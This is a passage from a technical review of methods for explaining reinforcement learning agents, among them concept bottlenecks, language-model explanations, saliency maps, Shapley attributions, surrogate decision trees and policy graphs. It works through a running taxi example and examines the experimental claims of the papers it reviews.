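This can happen because $f$ learns to act on whatever $g$ produces. If $g$ always reads the taxi's gauge two units too high, $f$ can learn to head for the station at "five" instead of "three". The taxi never runs out of fuel, but its explanation gives the wrong fuel level. The bottleneck guarantees that the concept values drive the action, but not that they measure the concepts they are named after.

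Some of the Pong errors are probably harmless. The ball's position along one axis has 176 possible values, and Ye and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it was off by one. In Boxing, they allowed an error of five pixels. They warn that the apparent transparency of such models could lead people to trust flawed decisions.

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that wrong labels can also cut the performance of concept bottleneck models by up to 25%. To reduce the damage, they propose a loss function that assumes only that a label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct, so it makes smaller corrections. They tested it on image classification, where the data do not shift with a policy.

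### Someone still has to choose the concepts

LICORICE starts from a known list of concepts, and Ye and colleagues describe making that list as a separate problem. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate part of it. Their algorithm takes a large bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as "fuel is below three", and picks a small subset for the policy to use.

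The idea is that a concept matters if the agent would confuse states that call for different actions without it. The algorithm measures the difference between two states by their Q-values:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_{a} \left| Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s',a) \right|$$

The Q-values of a taxi low on fuel and one with enough for the whole trip differ most for driving west, where they are −19.1 and 55.6, so $D$ is 74.7. A subset that leaves out fuel would merge these two states, and the policy would have to take the same action in both. The algorithm looks for the subset whose merged states differ as little as possible by this measure. The subset must also separate a fixed share of the pairs of states in which the trained policy acts differently.

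Raman and colleagues bound how much value a poor choice of concepts can lose. If $\epsilon$ is the largest $D$ between any two merged states, the best policy on those concepts loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. For the taxi, with $\epsilon$ at 74.7 and $\gamma$ at 0.95, the bound is almost 60,000, in a task where totals run from about −19 to 100. The bound supports keeping $\epsilon$ small, but it is too loose to predict how well this taxi would drive.

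In the experiments, the algorithm chose a quarter of the concepts in each bank, and the researchers compared it with random choice and two simple rules. When the concept values were always correct, agents using its concepts did best in four of five tasks, by margins from 5% in Boxing to 159% in Cart Pole, but did poorly in Pong. Good choices also made human corrections more useful. After a simulated user had corrected half of the chosen concepts, the agents' lead over the alternatives was 87% in a grid task but only 0.5% in Boxing.

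Raman and colleagues also report that the algorithm recovers concept sets chosen by hand. For a collection of bird photographs, it picked the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had picked. A rule that takes the concepts that vary most also picked those 112, so this test does not show that the algorithm matched the researchers' choice because it selects concepts relevant to decisions.

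People or a language model still have to supply the concepts in the bank, and in these experiments people also set the thresholds that turn numbers into yes-or-no concepts. The algorithm also needs Q-values from a policy already trained without concepts. If the bank had no concept for fuel, the omission could be detected from those Q-values, because two states that match on every concept in the bank would have very different values. The practical version of the algorithm can't detect the omission this way, because before it starts, it merges all states that no concept in the bank separates.

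A concept's importance can be measured without naming the concept. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent with numbered concepts that won every game against the program GnuGo. When random legal moves replaced the agent's own in the states assigned to concept C16, about 15% of all states, it won only 51.8% of games. The same change for most of the other concepts lowered its win rate by less than five percentage points. C16 clearly matters to this agent, but explaining the agent's play would still require finding out what C16 stands for.

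### Asking a language model for the reason

A language model can produce an explanation without a list of concepts, but it has to work out what the agent is doing. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 the recent history of an agent's states, actions and rewards and asked them to predict its next action. The models did better than chance in Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and did worse in harder tasks. Giving them more history improved their predictions up to a point, after which it sometimes made them worse.

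In one test by Lu and colleagues, the models labelled proposed next actions as right or wrong. GPT-3.5's answers were correct 67% of the time when compared with what the agent had done, but 60% of the time according to a human reviewer. The agent sometimes acted illogically, and the reviewer marked those actions as wrong. A person who knows how the task should be done can therefore give a low score to an accurate account of an agent that does it badly.

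Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *CausalXRL*, gave the language model more information in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. Their program first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. For a given state, it adds the tests along the tree's path from root to leaf, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", to the prompt. They call this path a behaviour representation. The language model uses this path to explain the agent's action, without access to the agent itself.

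Their main task was a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic saves victims. To know the right answers, the researchers wrote the agents' strategies by hand instead of training the agents. Rescue agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, search agents explore every room first, and fixed agents follow a set route and ignore everything else.

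In states that fit both the search and the rescue strategy, GPT-4 identified the strategy of search agents in 90% of cases when given the decision path, but in none when given samples of the agent's states and actions instead, or neither. Without the path, its explanations relied on the assumption that an agent in a disaster area is there to rescue people, so they were correct more often for rescue agents (60% and 70%). Each figure is based on only 20 explanations, but the gap between 90% and zero is large.

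A language model could make the same kind of mistake about a taxi that visits the station at the start of every trip, regardless of its fuel level. The decision path would help only if the records included trips that started with a full tank. If the tank was always low at the start, a tree that tests the fuel level and a tree that tests the time since departure would imitate the taxi equally well, and the explanation would depend on which tree the program built.

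The method also requires a lot of expert work. The prompt describes the task's rules and includes three explanations written by a person, one for each strategy. The researchers also had to state that rubble does not block movement, because the language model treated it as an obstacle. The decision tree needs named inputs, so the method cannot start from camera images. The trees matched the agents' actions 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, and the program gives no explanation when the tree's action differs from the agent's. Even when the actions match, the agent may have acted for a different reason, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

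### False details that readers did not mind

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 participants, mostly university students. The participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The language model wrote some of the explanations from the decision path and others from sample states and actions. The rest were either the decision path put directly into words or explanations written by a human expert.

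Predictions were significantly more accurate with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the bare path or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were roughly 4, 14 and 18 times higher in these three comparisons, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the path-based explanations and the expert's, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference.

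However, participants preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, and showed no significant preference between the path-based and sample-based ones, even though the sample-based ones were much worse for prediction. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but had accepted it because it could have been true of some other agent.

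The researchers also checked the explanations for hallucinations, meaning false information that a language model states as fact. These were much rarer in explanations based on the decision path. Hallucinations had no significant effect on how accurately participants made predictions, and generally did not affect how helpful they found an explanation. However, when path-based explanations contained false information, participants liked them less in comparison with the bare path.

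One reason may be that many false details have no bearing on the next move. For example, "The taxi is going to the station beside the church to refuel" leads to the right prediction even if there is no church. An explanation can also describe the scene without error and still give the wrong reason for the action, so a low rate of hallucination does not make an explanation faithful.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, because participants' suspicions were not significantly related to the real errors. However, the estimate is very imprecise. Based on its standard error, the odds that participants suspected an explanation with a real error could have been anywhere from a quarter to ten times the odds for one without. The study provides no evidence that readers can be relied on to catch errors, but it does not establish that they cannot detect them.

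### Giving the language model a smaller job

Some newer systems use the language model mainly to handle questions and take the evidence from elsewhere. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five cooperating language-model programs to match a question with an existing explanation tool, run the tool and put the result into words. Its test case was the control of four connected water tanks. The user does not need to know which tool to ask for, but the answer still has the tool's limits.

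Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, restrict the language model further, using it only to translate a question such as "when will you drive east?" into a database query. A separate program collects the matching records, turns numbers into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states, and keeps the conditions that hold in all the common states of each group. A fixed template then produces the answer, for example "fuel is low AND station is near". The researchers also tried three language models for writing the answers, but these left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

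The answers have a fixed form, so a program can turn them back into rules and count how often the rules pick the agent's recorded action. This tests the explanation without relying on whether readers find it convincing. Experts can set the levels by hand, or the program can derive them from the records, but the features still need names.

Both the test and the answer cover only when the agent acts, so readers have to work out why themselves. Terra and colleagues also applied their system to a telecommunications network, where a reader without training in the field might not be able to.

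## Saliency maps and what they show about a policy

A saliency map needs no list of named features, because it marks regions of the agent's own input. If the taxi's input is a camera image of the street and dashboard, a program can blur one small part of the image at a time and record how much the policy's output changes. The person looking at the map then has to recognize that a marked region is the fuel gauge and work out why it matters.

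### Blurring one region at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method of this kind. The agents were neural networks that played Atari games from the screen, with a memory of earlier frames. At each step, the network estimated the future reward and gave every possible action a score, called a logit. It then converted the logits into probabilities.

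The program takes the latest frame $I_t$ and a blurred copy of it, $A(I_t)$, and mixes the two around a pixel $(i,j)$:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is largest at the chosen pixel and fades to zero over a short distance, so the rest of the frame stays sharp. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits $\pi_u$:

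$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. Replacing the logits with the estimate of future reward gives a second map. The program tests every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 pixel frame needs 256 blurred versions. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a solid grey patch would add edges and colours that the network might react to.

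The researchers tested their saliency maps on agents with a deliberately built-in weakness. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the frames of three games, showing the move a strong player would make. One set of agents learned to imitate that player with these hints, and a control set learned with random hint pixels. Both sets played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished them, because the hint pixels were salient only for the agents that had learned to use them.

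The maps also helped 31 students compare two Breakout agents. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. This is good evidence that a map can expose an agent that relies on the wrong part of the screen, although this was an easy case because the hint pixels had only one possible use.

### Gradients, objects and attention

A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It is quick to compute but requires access to the network's internals. These tiny changes may not correspond to anything in the game, and Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps hard to read.

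To make an object map, a program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, covers each whole object with the background colour and measures the change in the Q-value. Someone has to supply the pictures, so this method also uses domain knowledge. An attention map shows the weights that the network computes for different parts of the image while choosing an action. The designer has to build the attention mechanism into the network before training.

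### Forty explanations, three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined what researchers had concluded from all four types of map. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, researchers took the salient regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They provided further experimental evidence for only three.

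One claim was that an agent in a racing game recognized dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and prepared for the next race. Another was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone could show this to be false. Three claims came with an experiment, including one that a Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorized positions. The researchers placed an extra pellet next to the agent's usual path, and it ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training.

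The review covers a small literature up to 2019, so the proportions may have changed since. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

They wrote each hypothesis in the same form: a certain concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested these hypotheses with ToyBox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that researchers can edit the game's state. The game then draws the new screen itself, so every picture the agent receives follows the game's own drawing rules.

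In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps often highlight it. This is often explained as the agent having learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when the whole wall moves sideways, but its saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern.

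Atrey and colleagues report only maps and saliency measurements for this test, not correlation coefficients. The result is evidence against the idea that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but the agent could still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died early. However, the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern.

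The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. For gradient maps, it was between 0.26 and 0.29 in three of the four conditions. The main text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The researchers counted saliency as zero after the agent died, so early deaths may have produced part of the correlations.

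The maps correctly showed that the score affected this agent's play, since altering the score reduced the agent's reward. But they showed little about which alterations would reduce reward the most, and therefore little about how the agent used the score.

The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies in Amidar. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency, where a negative number means that nearer enemies were more salient.

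| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemies moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, because such a strong correlation over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below the reported 0.35. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are not correlated, but in their figures for blur maps, all five enemies were significantly more salient when they were nearer during ordinary play.

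The blur maps are better evidence that experiments are needed than a complete absence of correlation would be, because someone who only watched the agent would have found a real pattern, most of which disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Only enemy 1 kept a significant correlation, of −0.126. The researchers had less data for the other four enemies, so they could have missed a weak effect. Gradient maps showed no effect of moving the enemies.

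### Why one map fits several explanations

Blurring changes the pixels but not the game state, so the agent receives an image that the game could never produce, and its training does not guarantee how it will respond. Suppose the taxi heads for the fuel station unless its gauge reads full. When the tank is not full, blurring the gauge may hardly change the output, because a blurred gauge does not look full either. The saliency map may then not highlight the gauge, even though the taxi's destination depends on it. Filling the tank in a simulator would reveal this dependence.

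*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution, meaning a division of credit among the inputs, to predict what happens when those inputs change in ways that appeared in training. By this standard, perturbation methods generally fail because their altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model, and gradient methods fail because the effect of a tiny change does not predict that of a larger one. An engineer could train the taxi on partly blurred pictures from the start, but that would not help with an agent that is already trained.

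Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show how the agent uses a region. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent's own paddle was salient before its winning shot, but the ball was not. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against one predictable opponent. But the agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. The agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, and blurring the ball would then also have had little effect. Changing the ball's course in the game could help distinguish the two explanations.

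Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration, as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. For example, Greydanus and colleagues had Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly, and the maps suggested that the agents were not tracking the ghosts. So the researchers checked the reward function and found that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero instead of a penalty. Adding a penalty and retraining the agents would have tested whether the missing penalty was the cause.

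Researchers still use the method for diagnosis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same blur but measures the change in an inner layer of the network instead of in its output.

### Maps for a single action

The formula for blur maps adds up changes across all actions, so it can highlight things that have little to do with the chosen one. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid this. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to one:

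$$p_s = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p_s - p_{s'}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action, $b$ runs over all the actions, $s$ is the original state and $s'$ the altered one, so $p_s$ is the chosen action's share in the original state. If hiding an object lowers every Q-value equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action and uses a standard measure of the difference between distributions, $D_{KL}$, to see how much the alteration shifts the shares of the remaining actions. The final score is high only if the chosen action loses much of its share and the others keep roughly the same shares relative to one another:

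$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

An example with invented Q-values shows the difference. Suppose the taxi's Q-values are 4 for driving east, 2 for west and 1 for north, so it drives east. The table shows the scores for hiding three objects. The blur-map formula here uses Q-values in place of logits.

| Hidden object | New values (east, west, north) | Blur-map formula | Object-map formula | SARFA |
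|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gauge | 2, 4, 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| Sign showing the fare | 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Barrier on the road north | 4, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The fare sign affects the taxi's expected earnings but not its direction, and only SARFA gives the sign a score of zero. SARFA gives the barrier a lower score relative to the gauge than the blur-map formula does, though the object-map formula gives the barrier a score of zero.

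Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players to solve puzzles, with or without saliency maps for the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish. The players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map, 40.8% with blur maps and 24.6% with object maps. The paper's text describes object maps as slightly better than none, which contradicts these figures. The study shows that a focused map can help people find a good move and that a poor map can be worse than none. It does not test whether maps help with other questions, such as what goal an agent is pursuing.

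SARFA's maps also matched the pieces that three chess experts had marked as important more closely than the older methods' maps did. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, while the agent may reason differently.

### When random maps do better

Huber and colleagues compared five saliency map methods on agents trained to play four Atari games. They first replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a map describes what the agent has learned, it should then change a great deal. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Measuring only the chosen action largely solved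 this problem.

They then tested whether the salient pixels mattered most to the agent. They hid the whole frame with either black or random pixels, uncovered about 1% of the pixels at a time, most salient first, and measured how quickly the agent's Q-value and advantage for its original action recovered. The advantage is how much better an action is than the alternatives.

No method did well on every test. With black pixels, SARFA was best at finding what mattered to the advantage in three of the four games. In Pac-Man, it scored 1.70, compared with 0.06 for a map of random numbers. With random pixels, all methods did poorly on the advantage, and the random map had the highest average in Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA improved on this test when it used blurring to make its maps, but with black pixels those maps did little better than a random map. Huber and colleagues conclude that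 a map shows how sensitive an agent is to one particular type of change.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test of whether an explanation is faithful, in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marked as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. When they remove pixels, the result can depend on what replaces them.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

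Recent work has tried to give attribution a firmer mathematical basis. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use them to divide an action's probability among the features of a state. If $F$ is the set of all features and $\tilde\pi(C)$ is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in $C$, the credit for feature $i$ is

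$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[\tilde\pi(C \cup \{i\}) - \tilde\pi(C)\Big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in probability when the agent learns that feature, taken over every order in which it could learn the features. Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit among features that satisfies four fairness conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the whole change in probability, and features that always contribute equally must receive equal credit.

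The fairness conditions do not determine what the agent would do without knowing a feature. Beechey and colleagues prefer to fill in a missing feature from states the agent visits that match the known features. This method can give credit to a feature the agent ignores. For example, the taxi that visits the station at the start of every trip might decide where to drive using only a trip clock. It spends half its time with a low tank and the clock at zero, when it drives east, and half with a full tank and a later time, when it drives west. Either the gauge or the clock is then enough to predict the move, so each gets a credit of 0.25 for driving east, even though the taxi doesn't use the gauge.

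The alternative is to fill in the missing feature independently of the others. The clock then gets the full credit of 0.5 and the gauge gets none, which is correct for this taxi. But the calculation depends on what the taxi would do with a full tank at the start of a trip, a state it has never been in. Beechey and colleagues argue that behavior in such states is hard to interpret, and that networks usually use every feature to some extent anyway. Users therefore need to know which method produced the numbers.

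Their framework can also divide the credit for the expected return among features. In one example, a car follows a road sign at a junction where both roads are equally long. The sign's direction gets credit for the turn but none for the return, because the other road would have been just as good. A saliency map of the policy's output would not show whether the sign affects the return.

Exact Shapley values require a separate calculation for every subset of features. Four features have 16 subsets, and 30 features have more than a billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to predict the values instead. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network, if trained perfectly, gives the exact values for every state the agent visits. Real training may fall short of this, which is another possible source of error in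 the explanation.

### What it takes to make and check a map

A blur map is one of the easiest explanations to produce. The program needs to alter the agent's input and read the policy's output, and it can work on an agent that someone else trained. SARFA also needs a Q-value for every action. If the agent outputs only its chosen action, neither formula can measure effects too small to change that action.

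The input also has to be something people can read, such as a picture, and not several hundred unlabelled sensor readings.

Checking an explanation based on a saliency map usually requires a simulator with an editable state. Atrey and colleagues note that some changes, such as moving the bricks in Breakout, are possible by redrawing the screen, but this takes more work. They also warn that repeated changes do not work well for agents with memory, which may carry over what they saw earlier.

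*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system that makes this kind of check part of producing an explanation. The system gives a language model four tools for explaining agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One of them, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, and the researchers treat its results as useful but potentially noisy. The language model may use only two of the tools to verify an explanation, one that edits the state and one that searches for changes that would alter the agent's decision. Both check their results against the agent's actual decisions.

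## Simpler copies of the policy and samples of its behaviour

A saliency map covers one decision, so someone who wants to know how the taxi drives in general would have to look at hundreds of maps and find the pattern herself. Other kinds of policy analysis start from records of the agent's behaviour. They can train a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate policy, to imitate the agent, or pick out short clips of the agent for people to watch.

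### Training a tree to imitate the agent

The obvious way to make a surrogate policy is to fit a decision tree to the agent's recorded states and actions. But the tree eventually makes a mistake and reaches a state that the agent would have avoided. For example, the taxi never drives away from the station with a nearly empty tank, so its records contain no example of what to do after that mistake.

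An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this problem by letting the tree act and labelling the states it reaches with the actions the agent would have taken there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it into an algorithm called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. The program runs the agent for a number of episodes and records each state with the agent's action.
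2. It draws a training set from the records, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
3. It fits a decision tree to this training set.
4. It lets the new tree act, labels every state the tree visits with the agent's choice, adds these examples to the records and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that does best in tests.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

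$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the agent's policy from state $s$. With the Q-values from the earlier taxi example, the weight is 57.6 on a low tank (38.5 minus −19.1) and only about 7 with plenty of fuel (55.6 minus 48.3). VIPER therefore draws the low-tank state about eight times as often. If an agent outputs only probabilities for its actions, the program uses their logarithms in place of Q-values.

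Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy that a computer could verify, so they meant the decision tree to replace the neural network. The tree could differ from the network as long as it performed well. But when people use the tree to explain the network, it misdescribes the agent wherever the two differ.

### When 95% agreement beats 98%

Fidelity is how often a surrogate policy chooses the same action as the agent. It counts every decision equally, so a surrogate can score well and still be wrong in the few states that matter most.

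Suppose the taxi starts 100 trips from the same cell, 98 of them with fuel to spare and two with fuel for only two moves. Its first move is west in the 98 trips and east in the other two. One surrogate tree has a single leaf, "drive west". Another tests the fuel level, but its threshold is slightly too high, so it also sends the taxi to refuel in five trips when it has enough fuel. Each unnecessary stop lowers that trip's return from 55.6 to 38.5.

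| Tree | Agreement on the first move | Return lost over 100 trips | Disagreement after VIPER's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive west | 98% | 115 | 14% |
| Refuel below a threshold that is too high | 95% | 86 | 4% |

An engineer choosing by fidelity would pick the first tree, which contains nothing about fuel and is wrong on exactly the two trips the onlooker would ask about. VIPER's weighting favours the second tree, because the two low-tank trips make up about 14% of the weighted training data.

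Bastani and colleagues prove that how often a copy matches the agent can be a very poor guide to how much reward it earns. In their example, the agent moves along a corridor and must turn off at a particular cell to collect a large reward. A policy that always moves left matches the agent in every state but one and earns nothing, while one that always moves right matches it in only one state but reaches another reward that is almost as large.

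Bastani and colleagues also found a rare error in one of their trees. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, as the neural network had. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. They repaired the tree by adding one condition at the top, which was enough for their purpose. But anyone who had used the original tree to explain the network would have described a weakness that the network didn't have.

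### What a readable size costs

Small trees are easier to read but often less faithful. Those that Madumal's group used for distal explanations matched only 68% of the agent's actions in one task.

Bastani and colleagues report reward instead of fidelity. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score in Atari Pong, where the maximum score is 21.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
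|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER needed six times as many nodes to gain the last point. For a simulated running robot, its tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always look up the rules that led to one action but cannot work through a deep tree by hand. The Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so explaining a single move would take at most 16 tests.

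Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared three kinds of tree on 13 small tasks: VIPER trees with at most eight leaves, trees with the same size limit optimized for the highest return, and exact copies of the best policy with no size limit. In a navigation task with 125 states, the exact copy had 68 decision nodes, while the optimized tree earned the same return with seven. The small tree presumably acts differently in states that hardly affect the return, so equal performance does not make it a faithful copy.

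The optimized trees came close to the best possible return in eight of the 13 tasks. VIPER trees sometimes did much worse. In one task, the agent has to cross a large, slippery frozen lake without falling into holes. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best policy, the VIPER tree scored 0.19 and the optimized tree 0.68. Vos and Verwer found that the VIPER tree had used some of its few leaves for the right side of the lake, which the best policy often visits but the small tree never reaches.

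Those leaves help explain the agent because they describe states it visits, though they would be wasted in a tree meant to replace it. The optimized tree performs better, but it does not imitate any agent. The optimizer calculates it from the full transition probabilities and rewards, so it could show a good way to drive the taxi without showing how the agent drives it.

### Policy graphs

Another kind of surrogate uses predicates, which are statements about the state, such as "the tank is low", that a person defines. To build a policy graph, a program records the agent's behaviour and merges all states in which the same predicates hold into one node. Each arrow shows an action and the node it led to, with the probability

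$$P(v', a \mid v) = \frac{\text{visits to } v \text{ followed by action } a \text{ and node } v'}{\text{visits to } v}$$

A program can search the graph to find when the agent takes a certain action, what it will do under given conditions, or why it did not take an expected action. To answer the last question, the program looks for predicates that distinguish the current node from nodes where the agent does take the expected action.

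If the taxi's graph has a predicate for a low tank, the 100 trips start from two nodes, and the taxi always drives east from one and west from the other. Without that predicate, all the trips start from the same node, and the graph shows the taxi driving west with 98% probability and east with 2%, so the detour looks random.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) examines this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. The researchers described each state with ten predicates. Eight covered the agent's own situation, such as what it was holding, whether the soup was ready and which way to go for a dish, and the other two covered what its partner was holding and the partner's direction.

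The researchers then built new agents that acted according to the graphs and compared them with the originals. When the task required collaboration, the predicates about the partner were crucial for reproducing the original agent's behaviour. For example, a cook might fetch a dish when its partner holds an onion and step aside when its partner carries soup. A graph with no predicates about the partner would merge these two situations and mix the two actions.

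An earlier test by the same group, in Cart Pole, shows that an agent following a graph can match the original agent's results without matching its movements. The original agent kept the pole up until the end in 78.65% of runs, and the graph-following agent did so in 78.16%. But the two agents' average cart movements had a correlation of only 0.26. The graph-following agent also let the pole fall after 25 to 50 steps in a noticeable number of runs, which the researchers attributed to the simplified states.

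*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) extends the plain policy graph, which can only answer questions about the agent's immediate action. The user proposes goals that the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and a program calculates from the graph how well the agent's behaviour fits each goal at each moment. The user has to come up with both the goals and the predicates. Other researchers have derived predicates automatically from a decision tree, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that people may not understand these predicates. For example, "sugar high" would depend on an arbitrary threshold.

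### Rules in first-order logic

A more recent method also depends on terms chosen by a person. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) search for the shortest set of logical rules that fits an agent's recorded states and actions. The user defines the predicates used in the rules, and someone designs a function that translates each state into those predicates. For a car at a road junction, the predicates included whether another vehicle was in the same lane, directly in front or closer than a given distance. According to the learned rules, the car adjusts its speed mainly according to its distance from crossing vehicles and speeds up only if its way is clear.

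Veronese and colleagues propose several measures for such rules that do not require a user study. One of them, the activation rate, shows how often the rules account for an action $a$ that the agent took:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules implied } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

The activation rate depends on the predicates someone chose, though not on readers' opinions. It also does not count cases in which the rules imply an action and the agent does something else. The rule "drive west", with no conditions, would have an activation rate of 100% for the taxi, because it applies every time the taxi drives west. The search does take these cases into account, because each example also lists the actions the agent did not take.

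### Choosing what people should watch

People can also learn about an agent by watching it, but most of a taxi's moves are dull. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects short clips automatically. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

While the agent runs, the program keeps a fixed number of the most important states, each in a clip with a few steps before and after it. A second version also avoids clips that are too similar. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a state's importance equals its weight in VIPER.

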